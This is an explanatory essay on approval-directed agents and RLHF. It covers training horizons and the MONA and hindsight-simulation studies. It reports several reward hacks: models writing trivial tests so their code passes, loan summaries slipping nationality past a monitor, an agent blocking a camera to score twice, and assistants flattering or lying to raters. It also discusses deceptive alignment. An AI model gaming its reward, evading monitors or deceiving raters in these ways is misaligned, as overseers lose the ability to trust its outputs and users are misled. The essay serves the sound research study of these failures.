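IDA is designed to address a trade-off between ability and safety. If people reward a system according to how satisfied they are with the consequences of its choices, it can discover strategies that no human knows, but a slightly wrong reward can lead to disaster. Rewarding it according to how reasonable each choice looks keeps it closer to human judgement but also makes that judgement a limit on its ability. IDA gets its additional ability from the amplified overseer, so each round of training can stay close to decisions the overseer understands. It was an open question whether both steps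 would preserve the system's good intentions over many rounds.

Cotra's example uses imitation for distillation, but the overseer can rate the new model's actions instead. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, relies more on these ratings and uses imitation mainly to get the new agent started. The agent tries to maximize something like the score from 1 to 5 that people would give each action if they had just seen it. The amplified overseer also audits the agent at random, questioning it in great detail about its reasons and punishing it severely if any of them seem subversive.

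The new agent is supposed to be stronger than the previous one but weaker than the amplified overseer, so that its plans don't fool the overseer. The audits also depend on the agent's explanations matching its actual reasoning, which nobody could guarantee. At the time, Christiano was working more on getting AI systems to explain their reasoning comprehensibly than on any other part of the programme.

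Approval of individual actions was still central to Christiano's plans in 2018, four years after the original post. By then he was also training agents on human feedback at OpenAI, with a much simpler overseer.

### Christiano's account of 2023

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to explain why he had worked on RLHF. He started from a view he had held since 2015, that the simplest plausible strategies for aligning an AI have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train the AI to produce highly rated actions. Other AI systems might help people with the rating. He contrasted this approach with trying to write down human values formally.

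This is recognisably the idea behind Hugh and Arthur. An evaluator who goes by expected consequences can judge an action before its results arrive, and judges the action rather than a goal. But Christiano was describing how people should train a model, not how the trained model should choose its actions.

Christiano expected simple versions to have problems and possibly fail completely. People find consequences hard to evaluate, and a model might behave well during training and later cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. Amplification was one of the remedies that interested him. Before 2017, however, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they had little interest in how it might fail at a higher level. The remedies also required learning from expensive feedback. He worked on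 RLHF partly to overcome this obstacle.

When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using feedback generated by an algorithm. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. In the resulting experiments, people compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and a model learned to predict their preferences. The agent then used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the total predicted reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. An agent trained this way can learn to choose an action because it leads to rewards for later actions, which the 2014 definition excludes.

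Christiano hoped to apply the method to language models by mid-2018 and to have a first amplification prototype by the end of that year. By his own estimate, both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI to start from RLHF and go beyond it, built a larger team that completed its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and in its next paper the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members then began the production work that led to InstructGPT. Others started on simple tasks in which people needed AI systems to solve parts of the problem, which was closer to amplification.

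The remedies therefore came after the basic method, as separate projects. Christiano and Amodei had described amplification as building on OpenAI's human-feedback work because it used a reward predictor. In 2023 Christiano counted RLHF among the "basic solutions" that researchers should implement before working on harder problems. He said that two more ambitious methods build directly on it: debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate their successors. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* likewise has separate pillars for training on human feedback, where it places InstructGPT, and for training AI systems to assist human evaluation.

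This history is good evidence that approval-directed agents and RLHF share an origin. Christiano proposed the first and helped to create the second, and he saw both as ways to put human evaluation of actions at the centre of training. The history is much weaker evidence that chat models are approval-directed agents. Christiano didn't call them that in his 2023 account, and neither he nor his collaborators seem to have done so elsewhere. I wouldn't read much into the omission by itself, because he was defending the value of the research and had no particular reason to classify its products. The plan he described is stronger evidence against the label, because a strong approval-directed agent needs an overseer whose abilities grow with its own, and RLHF was the stage before such an overseer existed.

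Christiano also thought that people overestimated RLHF's effect. When a commenter credited it with most of ChatGPT's success, he answered that the conversational format and easy public access had mattered much more. He believed ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. If he was right, training on approval helped the first popular chat models but was not essential to their success.

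### Looser uses of the term

Other researchers have used "approval" and "approval-directed" differently, and whether chat models count as approval-directed depends on the usage. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines approval-based amplification as training a model $M$ to maximise the approval of $\text{Amp}(M)$, a human who can consult $M$. Ordinary RLHF is similar, except that the human judges without consulting $M$.

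Hubinger doesn't assume that training a model on approval in this way would make it approval-directed. An approval rating rewards a single step, so it is compatible with a myopic model, which evaluates its output by a fixed standard rather than by the output's consequences. But a model optimizing for later consequences could earn the same ratings during training. In a footnote, Hubinger says that verifying that the model is myopic could make approval-based amplification a way to produce approval-directed agents.

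Hubinger also explains why replacing imitation with approval is risky. If $M$ imitates $\text{Amp}(M)$ perfectly, repeated training approaches the behaviour of a huge tree of people consulting one another. If $M$ maximises approval, the tree also contains models at every level, each maximising the approval of a person who consults an earlier model. Any of these models may have learned to game the ratings, for example by offering an idea that sounds compelling and proves useless when someone tries it. But people may recognise good ideas they could never have produced, so training on approval could also achieve more than imitation.

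Oesterheld's definition is broader still, covering any agent that maximises an overseer's score. His main result, which concerns Newcomb's problem, shows what the definition leaves out. In this problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. Someone who treats the choice as evidence about the prediction values the closed box alone at $900,000 and both boxes at $101,000. Someone who considers only what the choice can cause takes both, since the contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

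If the overseer waits to see how much money the agent gets and bases the reward on that, the agent's own way of deciding determines which boxes it takes. If the overseer sees only the choice and rewards its expected value, the overseer's way of evaluating choices determines this instead, because the agent can directly cause a higher reward by choosing what the overseer values more. Christiano wanted the overseer to be able to settle such questions so that designers wouldn't have to build in the answers. Oesterheld's definition covers both kinds of agent, but the overseer can settle these questions only for the second kind.

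| Sense of "approval-directed" | What it requires | Whether RLHF chat models qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2014 decision rule | The agent predicts an overseer's considered ratings and takes the action with the highest expected rating | Only if the trained model chooses in this way, which the use of human ratings in training doesn't establish |
| Christiano's 2015 training scheme | Training rewards actions that score well with a human operator, who has help from other agents | Partly, because people supply the judgements but usually lack the help |
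| Hubinger's route through approval-based amplification | Training rewards the approval of a human who can consult the model, and a check confirms that the model is myopic | No, unless developers add both the assistance and the check |
| Oesterheld's model | The agent maximises the score it receives from any overseer | Yes, to the extent that the model maximises its reward |

The claim that outcome-based training abandoned approval-direction can be true only if the term covers RLHF but not training with a verifier. Oesterheld's sense of the term covers both. The claim is most plausible under Christiano's 2015 scheme, which requires a human operator but doesn't require the agent to compare predicted ratings when it acts. However, RLHF matches only part of that scheme.

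## What counts as one action when a chat model is trained

Christiano's 2014 definition requires an agent to choose each action for that action's own rating, not for ratings that later actions may earn. Whether RLHF trains a model to do this depends on whether a token, a response or a whole conversation counts as one action.

It does so through the optimization horizon, which is the number of actions whose rewards count when training adjusts one of them. If $r_t$ is the reward for action $t$, training with a horizon of $k$ adjusts that action to increase

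$$r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_{t+k-1}$$

Christiano's definition requires a horizon of one. The return is then just $r_t$, so an action gets no credit for setting up a better-rated action later.

### Video clips and summed rewards in 2017

The first large RLHF experiments, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The team hid the usual reward from the agents and blacked out the score on the Atari screen. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. The team collected 700 comparisons for a robotics task and 5,500 for a game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

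With that much feedback, the robotics agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari agents improved substantially at most of the games, but the one trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert. The team also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

The comparisons trained a predictor that gave every time step its own reward, $\hat r_t$. A clip's total determined how likely a person was to prefer it. The agent then learned to maximise

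$$\hat r_t+\gamma\,\hat r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\,\hat r_{t+2}+\dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount, makes later rewards count for less. For the Atari games $\gamma$ was 0.99. A clip lasted 25 time steps, and a reward that far ahead still counted for 78% of its value. A reward 100 steps ahead, nearly seven seconds later, counted for 37%. An agent could therefore learn to accept a poor reward now for better ones well beyond the end of any clip that a contractor had seen.

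This fails Christiano's test. The method needed a long horizon because Christiano and colleagues told the contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks, a contractor would reward the moment when a block broke, and the learning algorithm had to discover that moving the paddle early leads to broken blocks. In the 2014 proposal, Hugh supplies this foresight by rating an action more highly if he expects it to turn out well.

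Contractors did use some foresight without being asked to. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards overtaking a car. The resulting agent did better than one trained on the game's real reward, because that one rarely overtook a car by chance. But judging one action at a time would have been impractical in these tasks. A robotics clip contained between 15 and 60 time steps, so a single action lasted a tenth of a second at most. Performance fell when the team replaced clips with single frames, and they estimated that making up the difference would have required many more comparisons.

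### One prompt, one response, one score

InstructGPT's training had no later actions to plan for. Ouyang and colleagues call it a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine on which one pull does not affect the next. In each episode, the model answered a random customer prompt, the reward model scored the response, and the episode ended. The response did not affect which prompt came next. Training ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 different prompts, so the model answered each prompt about eight times on average. If the response is the action, the horizon is one and InstructGPT passes the test.

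At the level of tokens it does not. The reward model scores only the finished response, and Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount. In a response of $n$ tokens, training adjusts token $t$ according to

$$G_t=r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\sum_{k=t}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it in the response. The sum is the penalty, applied token by token, for drifting from the starting model. The score $r_\theta(x,y)$ is included in full for every token, even the first token of a response that reaches the limit of about 1,000 tokens.

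Suppose a user asks whether to invest their savings in a friend's restaurant. Responses that begin with "Yes" score 0.5 on average, and responses that begin with "That", as in "That depends", score 0.8. Leaving the penalty aside, training makes "That" more likely as a first word because of the tokens that usually follow it, not because anyone prefers the word itself to "Yes".

Cutting the horizon to one token would not fix this, because the score arrives at the end and would train only the choice of the last token. People would have to rate individual tokens. A critic of OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation suggested something similar. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, an annotator can mark "Canada" as the mistake, and training can make that word less likely there. This would be approval of very small actions. It suits factual errors better than faults such as a badly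 organised explanation, which can't be traced to a single token. Standard RLHF kept one score per response.

### Where an action ends in the 2014 text

Christiano allowed an action to be as small as one step in a search for a chess move, so he doesn't rule out counting a single token as an action. In the version of Arthur that learns from examples, Arthur picks an action, advances its clock and records what its sensors show. This suggests that an action can be no larger than what Arthur does between one observation and the next.

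An ordinary chat response can count as one action because the model learns nothing new about the world until it has finished writing. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses a single mathematical framework for tokens and conversation turns, which makes them easy to compare. After each token, the environment just adds that token to the text, but after each turn it adds a message from someone the model doesn't control, which the model may not have predicted.

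Without some limit of this kind, the test could not distinguish between training methods. A developer could call a whole conversation, or a whole game of chess, one action with one rating, and any method would then have a horizon of one. The limit also matters for agents that use tools, since they receive new observations throughout a long task.

Treating the whole response as one action therefore fits the 2014 text best. InstructGPT's failure when each token is treated as an action matters less, because choosing the next token could reasonably count as one of the low-level operations that Christiano allowed to follow simple heuristics.

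Treating the whole response as the action, however, makes the set of possible actions very large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4505}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens. Christiano had conceded that a very large set of actions may contain one that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstands it. In discussion with readers of the post, he named a small set of options as one of the main protections against Arthur manipulating Hugh, and suggested making actions too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. A thousand tokens is enough for a misleading argument or a working piece of malicious code. InstructGPT's training meets the requirement to reward each action for its own rating, but its actions are so large that much of the intended protection is lost.

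### A worked example with two replies

Rating replies differs from rating conversations as soon as there are two replies. Suppose a user asks how much tax they owe on some rental income and doesn't say which country they live in. Reply A guesses the country and gives a confident, detailed answer, which raters score at 0.9. The guess is wrong, so the next reply has to retract most of that answer and gets 0.3. Reply B asks where the user lives. Raters find this less impressive and give it 0.6, but the next reply answers the right question and gets 0.9.

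| What training counts | Reply A | Reply B | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply's own rating | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Its own rating plus half of the next one | 1.05 | 1.05 | Neither |
| Both ratings in full | 1.2 | 1.5 | B |

Training on separate responses favours A. This training may include second replies, but it treats the earlier conversation as a fixed prompt, so the low score for backing down never counts against the guess that made backing down necessary. Training on the whole conversation favours B if the second rating has more than half the weight of the first.

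Approval-directed agents don't have to guess. The guess in the example comes from pairing a horizon of one with raters who don't look ahead. Hugh considers an action at length before he rates it, so he would probably realise that the user may live somewhere else and give B the higher rating straight away, perhaps 0.8 against 0.4. An agent with a horizon of one would then ask the question. Adding the next reply's rating would count the benefit of asking twice. Farquhar and colleagues later formalised this combination of far-sighted ratings and short-sighted training.

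Lang and colleagues argue the opposite, using clarifying questions as their example. They say a rater can hardly know whether asking is better than answering without seeing how the user responds and what the model does next. They call the single-turn approach "myopic reward maximization" and propose that raters compare whole conversations.

### Training on whole conversations

They tested this with a simulated teacher and student. Google's Gemini model wrote conversations in which a teacher explains a topic without knowing at first how the student prefers to learn, such as through class discussion. They trained two small language models on these conversations, one for each role. They then trained the teacher further with several kinds of feedback, all from language models rather than people.

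One kind of feedback compared two possible replies at the same point in a conversation, and the instructions were to choose the one with the better effect on the conversation as a whole. This is fairly close to how Hugh would rate, since he would judge one action at a time while considering what follows. The alternative was to compare two complete conversations and train every reply towards the preferred kind. Lang and colleagues did this with a multi-turn version of RLHF, in which a reward model scores the finished conversation, and with a new method, MTPO, which drops the reward model and trains the policy on direct comparisons between its own conversations. Gemini then judged 1,000 conversations for each pairing.

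| Share of comparisons in which Gemini preferred conversation-level training to reply-level RLHF | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO (its best variant) | 72.3% | 95.1% |

The team also played out the conversation after each of the two replies and had the reply-level rater compare the endings. A smaller model acting as judge still preferred conversation-level training (multi-turn RLHF) about 59% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that the effect of one reply on a whole conversation is hard to judge. They add that an estimate of how a conversation will go becomes outdated as training changes the teacher.

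The result is good evidence that reply-level training can make a conversation much worse. It is weaker evidence against far-sighted approval, because the judges scored whole conversations, which is what the winning methods were trained for, and because the reply-level rater was a prompted language model rather than an overseer with hours to think and detailed knowledge of the teacher.

Conversation-level training also brings back the kind of incentive that Christiano wanted to avoid. Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price. The offer looks bad on its own but may help raise the final price. If the reward is the final price, training reinforces whatever opening worked, including one that misled the customer. An overseer who rates each message can mark down a misleading one even if it would have led to a better sale.

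Newer work suggests that training on single responses remained common. *ICPO* (2026) describes existing reinforcement learning as improving performance only in single turns. It reports that models often fail to recover from a wrong assumption made early in a conversation, much as in reply A. Its method supplements outcome-based training and raised multi-turn performance by 75% on average. A short horizon can therefore arise without human ratings, since a verifier can also score one response at a time.

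At the opposite extreme, *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a model through conversations with itself and bases the reward on the final outcome. It builds on a method that computes one advantage for a complete run and applies it to every token in every turn. In a conversation of ten replies with 100 tokens each, all 1,000 tokens would get the same advantage, including those in a rude reply that did no lasting harm. No reply has its own rating, so an approval-directed agent has nothing to aim at until the conversation is over.

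Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested whether training over several turns prevents reward hacking. In their main experiment, a clinical counselling model read a conversation with a patient and wrote the next reply, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored that reply. The score kept rising during training, but performance on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. In another experiment, the model talked with a simulated user for several turns during training and still exploited the reward model's errors.

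One habit that Baldo and colleagues found was beginning replies with "Okay", which went from almost none to about 60% of replies. A rater who sees one such reply has no reason to object, since a counsellor can reasonably say "Okay". The fault only appears across many replies, so even careful rating of single replies would miss it. To catch it, the team had a second model review batches of replies every few training steps and write penalties for suspicious patterns. Arthur could pick up the same habit unless Hugh had a record of Arthur's other replies to consult when rating.

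### The 2023 dispute over short-sightedness

In 2023, participants in an online discussion of AI alignment argued over whether RLHF had removed a valuable safety property. Critics of RLHF said that base models such as GPT-3 are "myopic" because they are trained only to predict the next token, whereas RLHF trains a model to choose each token to improve the whole response. They argued that a sufficiently capable model would then learn to plan its response from the first word, and might plan it to manipulate the person rating it. They feared that this increased the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later.

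One participant replied that RLHF doesn't remove short-sightedness in any interesting sense. A base model that predicts its training text well will produce far-sighted behaviour, the participant argued, because people with long-term aims wrote much of that text. The participant described RLHF as roughly training a model to predict the next token of a high-scoring response. Nobody knew how either prediction objective shaped a model's reasoning, and the participant saw no evidence yet that the two shaped it differently in the way that mattered.

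A critic replied that in a game where human players always make the same mistake, a model trained by reinforcement learning would eventually find the better move. The participant agreed, but said that a base model could also find it if told in the prompt that the player went on to win.

The participant's main point was that a model would be acceptable if it optimised only its score for the current response, within a single episode. The danger, on this view, is a model that pursues a goal much further in the future and earns good scores in each episode as a means to it. Such a model could just as well learn to predict tokens accurately as a means to the same goal, so the critics needed to show that RLHF makes this kind of model more likely. The participant conceded that RLHF would ultimately produce systems that try to fool their raters.

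This is a convincing reply to the claim that planning across a response leads to deceptive alignment, but it concerns which systems are dangerous, not which are approval-directed. A model trained on whole conversations fails Christiano's test even if its goals don't extend beyond the current conversation. A model trained on single responses passes when judged only by how it is rewarded, though it may have learned longer-term goals that earn the same rewards.

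A short horizon does not prevent flattery, as the concession about fooling raters suggests. In the earlier example of the flattering report, even a version of AIXI that looks only one step ahead would flatter Hugh, because it maximises the rating it receives. Arthur's protection came from comparing both reports as Hugh would rate them in the same mood. In RLHF, raters judge a response after reading it, so the flattery's effect on them can influence the score. A horizon of one response removes the incentive to flatter a user now for a better rating next time, but not the incentive to flatter for the current rating.

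## Whether the rating looks ahead or waits for results

To give a foresight rating, the rater judges an action by how good it looks in advance. To give a hindsight rating, the rater waits to see the action's real or simulated consequences. Oesterheld inferred that Christiano considered foresight ratings crucial, and the most fully developed successor to Christiano's proposal requires them. If the original proposal required them too, training on hindsight ratings could not be approval-directed in the original sense.

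A strict ban on hindsight is a later addition to the proposal. The 2014 post on Arbital allows the imagined Hugh to use hindsight. In the version that learns from examples, a clever enough Arthur works out that a rating means whatever Hugh will enter retroactively. The bridge example is closer to a ban, because Christiano wanted Hugh to reward the action that is best given what Arthur knows beforehand. But that is advice on how to rate well, and Hugh could follow it even after seeing whether the bridge held.

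A chess example shows the purpose of the tightening. If Hugh rates a queen sacrifice after seeing that it won the game, he will approve of it, even if he would not have seen the point in advance. Arthur can then play the sacrifice whenever it predicts a win, so Hugh's skill at chess no longer limits Arthur's play. But Arthur is now choosing moves by their predicted results, much as a goal-directed player would. It will also favour any move that makes the result look better to Hugh than it is.

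### The MONA objective

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the stricter version into a training method called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). They say Christiano's approval-directed agents have a similar conceptual target. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

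Their worry comes from strategies that people cannot understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. When the reward may contain mistakes, a baffling strategy that scores well might be brilliant or might just exploit a mistake, and people may be unable to tell which.

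Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+E\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is again the discount. MONA trains it to maximise

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. There is no longer a sum over later rewards, so training can reward planning ahead only through this estimate, which the overseer must make without seeing what the action led to.

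In the coding task, a model writes tests and then a program to pass them. Suppose it can write varied tests or trivial ones, and a rater who checks only whether tests are correct gives either set 0.9. The model's program would pass 60% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. In the experiment, the reward for tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for code. Ignoring the discount, the test-writing step under ordinary reinforcement learning would earn 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for varied tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for trivial ones, so training would favour trivial tests. Under MONA, that step would earn 0.09 for either set, so the model would gain nothing by making its later job easier.

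### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about this difference using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could do better by controlling it directly. In a diagram with one decision, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to a reward the agent maximises.

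In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation, which affects the one after that, and the reward from each one counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, the agent chooses each action to maximise only the immediate reward and the approval for that action, so it has an incentive to control only those two rewards and the immediate situation.

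The agent still has a reason to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for example by making a rater think an action will turn out well. But it no longer has a reason to prepare a manipulation now that would raise later ratings. The proof also depends on the diagram having no arrow from later situations back to the approval. If the overseer waits for results, that arrow exists, and the agent again has an incentive to control the results.

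The theorem concerns incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent could carry out the first half of a hack because that half happens to earn a high rating by itself, and then need little foresight to finish. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model to which developers have given a "character" may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

They also prove that an agent trained this way can outperform its overseer. Suppose the overseer can accurately estimate how well he would do if he took over after each possible action. On his own he would play move A and win 60% of the time, but he can see that he would win 65% of the time if he took over after move B. The agent plays B and repeats the comparison on its next turn. If training works perfectly, the agent does at least as well as the overseer would have done alone. This is a formal version of Christiano's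 hope that many well-judged small decisions could add up to more than Hugh could manage himself. It would still not produce Move 37 unless the overseer could see the move's value.

### Three experiments

The team tested MONA in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step so that only the horizon differed. The first was the coding task, where they trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method. The model already wrote good code, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward than the one trained normally, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models tried the trivial-test strategy during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

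In the second setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The model was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The team generated the applications so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, but cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

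Over five runs, ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the score above that limit while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent's performance fell sharply when the team changed only the applicants' nationalities, which showed that information about nationality was still reaching the decision. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

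The third setting was Camera Dropbox, a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, after which the camera detects the box and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. Each box in the hole gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives -0.01. Step penalties total at most 0.5 over a full 50-step episode, so pushing in a second box always increases the total reward.

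The setting was simple enough to compute the agent's best behaviour at every optimization horizon. With MONA's horizon of one, the agent pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. The team also added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which it performed well without hacking. When MONA training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent learned to stop.

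Farquhar and colleagues built all three settings to contain a multi-step hack, so we can learn little from the results about how often such hacks occur in practice. But the results are good evidence for the mechanism, because shortening the horizon removed the hack in each case without any new information about what was wrong.

### Approval computed from results

A short horizon was not enough by itself. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision after each summary, and the team used the reward for that decision as the approval. Training still adjusted each summary only for its own rating, but the agent's summaries again led to decisions that depended on nationality.

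Freezing the second model had removed any reason for the agent to cooperate with its future self, but the agent could still learn what made the frozen model score well. When approval is based on what happened after an action, maximising approval for that action is close to maximising the eventual reward. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on its real consequences.

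They rank six ways of constructing approval, from safest to least safe. Their main experiments used the one in the second row.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how he would finish the task himself after the action | Gives no credit for plans he couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does | Gives credit only where he can see why the action helps |
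| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee that a hack will score well and not mention that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task himself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward he gets | The agent can nudge him into completing a hack without realising it |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Similar to ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent can't exploit anything the simulator lacks |
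| Plays out the whole attempt in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The contractors who compared responses for InstructGPT belong near the second row of the table. They judged how good a finished response was without seeing whether the customer who wrote the prompt later used the response successfully. How far ahead they thought is a separate question, though Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research finding that human feedback often contains foresight. A rater who runs a program before scoring it belongs further down the table, as does a user who clicks "thumbs up" a week after following some advice.

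A verifier's place on the scale depends on the task and on how training assigns credit. When a model solves a mathematics problem in one response, the verifier checks an answer already in that response, so it observes no later consequence. Under MONA, the score would count as an immediate reward, which is compatible with a horizon of one. If an agent instead edits a program over 50 steps, a verifier runs the tests at the end, and training credits all 50 steps with the result, this is ordinary reinforcement learning and belongs in the last row.

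The scale doesn't separate human ratings from automatic ones. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from a hand-written program or an AI system, as long as it doesn't depend on the action's results. A program that scores each step in advance could therefore meet their requirement, but a person who rates only final results would not.

### Ratings after a simulated purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that asking raters to look ahead causes problems. They say that people who rate a response before its consequences arrive are rating their own prediction of those consequences, and the response can change that prediction. Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the response.

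The main experiment concerned a shopping assistant. A customer had three products to choose from and wanted one with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the assistant could see a table of the products' features, so the customer had to ask. The customer then bought one product or none. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product without the feature was worth −1. Buying one with the feature was worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product was worth 1.

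Leaving out some notation, the two ways of valuing a conversation are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=E_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)]\qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=E_{s\sim w}\,[U(s)]$$

where $s$ is the true state of the world and $U(s)$ is how well things are likely to go for the customer in that state. The foresight value averages over $b$, the customer's beliefs after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value averages over $w$, the beliefs of a separate simulator that can work without reading the conversation.

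Suppose the assistant falsely says a television has 8K resolution, which leaves the customer 90% sure it is the cheapest suitable one. The customer expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. If the assistant honestly says that none of the televisions qualifies, the customer buys nothing and gets a value of 0. The false answer therefore gets the higher foresight rating, 0.8 against 0. Its hindsight rating is lower than the honest answer's, −1 against 0, because the television turns out to be unsuitable.

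Liang and colleagues trained two small Llama models as assistants, using 10,000 comparisons. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. After ordinary RLHF, one of the small models received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value to customers was −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, its satisfaction rating was only 0.41, but the true value was 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, the true value was still 0.12.

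They then recruited 200 people to shop using prewritten replies from the other small model, trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

| Average result in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
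| Satisfaction after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they saw what they had bought, so contractors giving immediate ratings could not have told the assistants apart. The training also affected behaviour outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the model's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

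Liang and colleagues also show mathematically that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to the truth. If the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, the error from ignoring everything later is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 0.05 after 50 steps. The argument assumes that the rewards in the outcomes shown to the rater are the right ones.

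### Why both results can hold

That assumption held in the shop but not in the loan task. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, and the assistant couldn't change the product table the simulator used. The problem was the customer's prediction, so replacing it with the outcome helped. In the loan task, the final reward was wrong because it favoured decisions based on nationality. Tying approval more closely to that reward made approval a more accurate guide to a faulty goal.

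The two teams also dealt with different kinds of hack. A false claim about a television earns its high rating in one reply, whereas the loan agent had to prepare its decision one step earlier. Farquhar and colleagues describe the hindsight method as a remedy for single-step hacks. For future systems with superhuman abilities, however, they think it safer to keep rating actions before the results are known and find other ways to deal with single-step hacks. They don't recommend MONA for today's models, whose hacks developers can probably detect and patch.

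The customer's lack of information could also explain the shopping result, and this explanation fits the 2014 proposal better. The customer who gave immediate ratings couldn't see the product table, while the assistant could. Christiano's two-box argument requires an overseer who knows at least as much as the agent. An overseer who could see the table would have rejected the false claim before anyone bought a television. Comparing immediate with later ratings therefore can't separate the benefit of hindsight from the benefit of knowing the facts.

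Rating in hindsight is most useful when the rater knows less than the model and the results are easy to judge and hard to tamper with. Much ordinary chat is like this, such as questions about products, restaurants and recipes. Long tasks fit less well because the agent has more chances to influence the evidence people use to judge the result.

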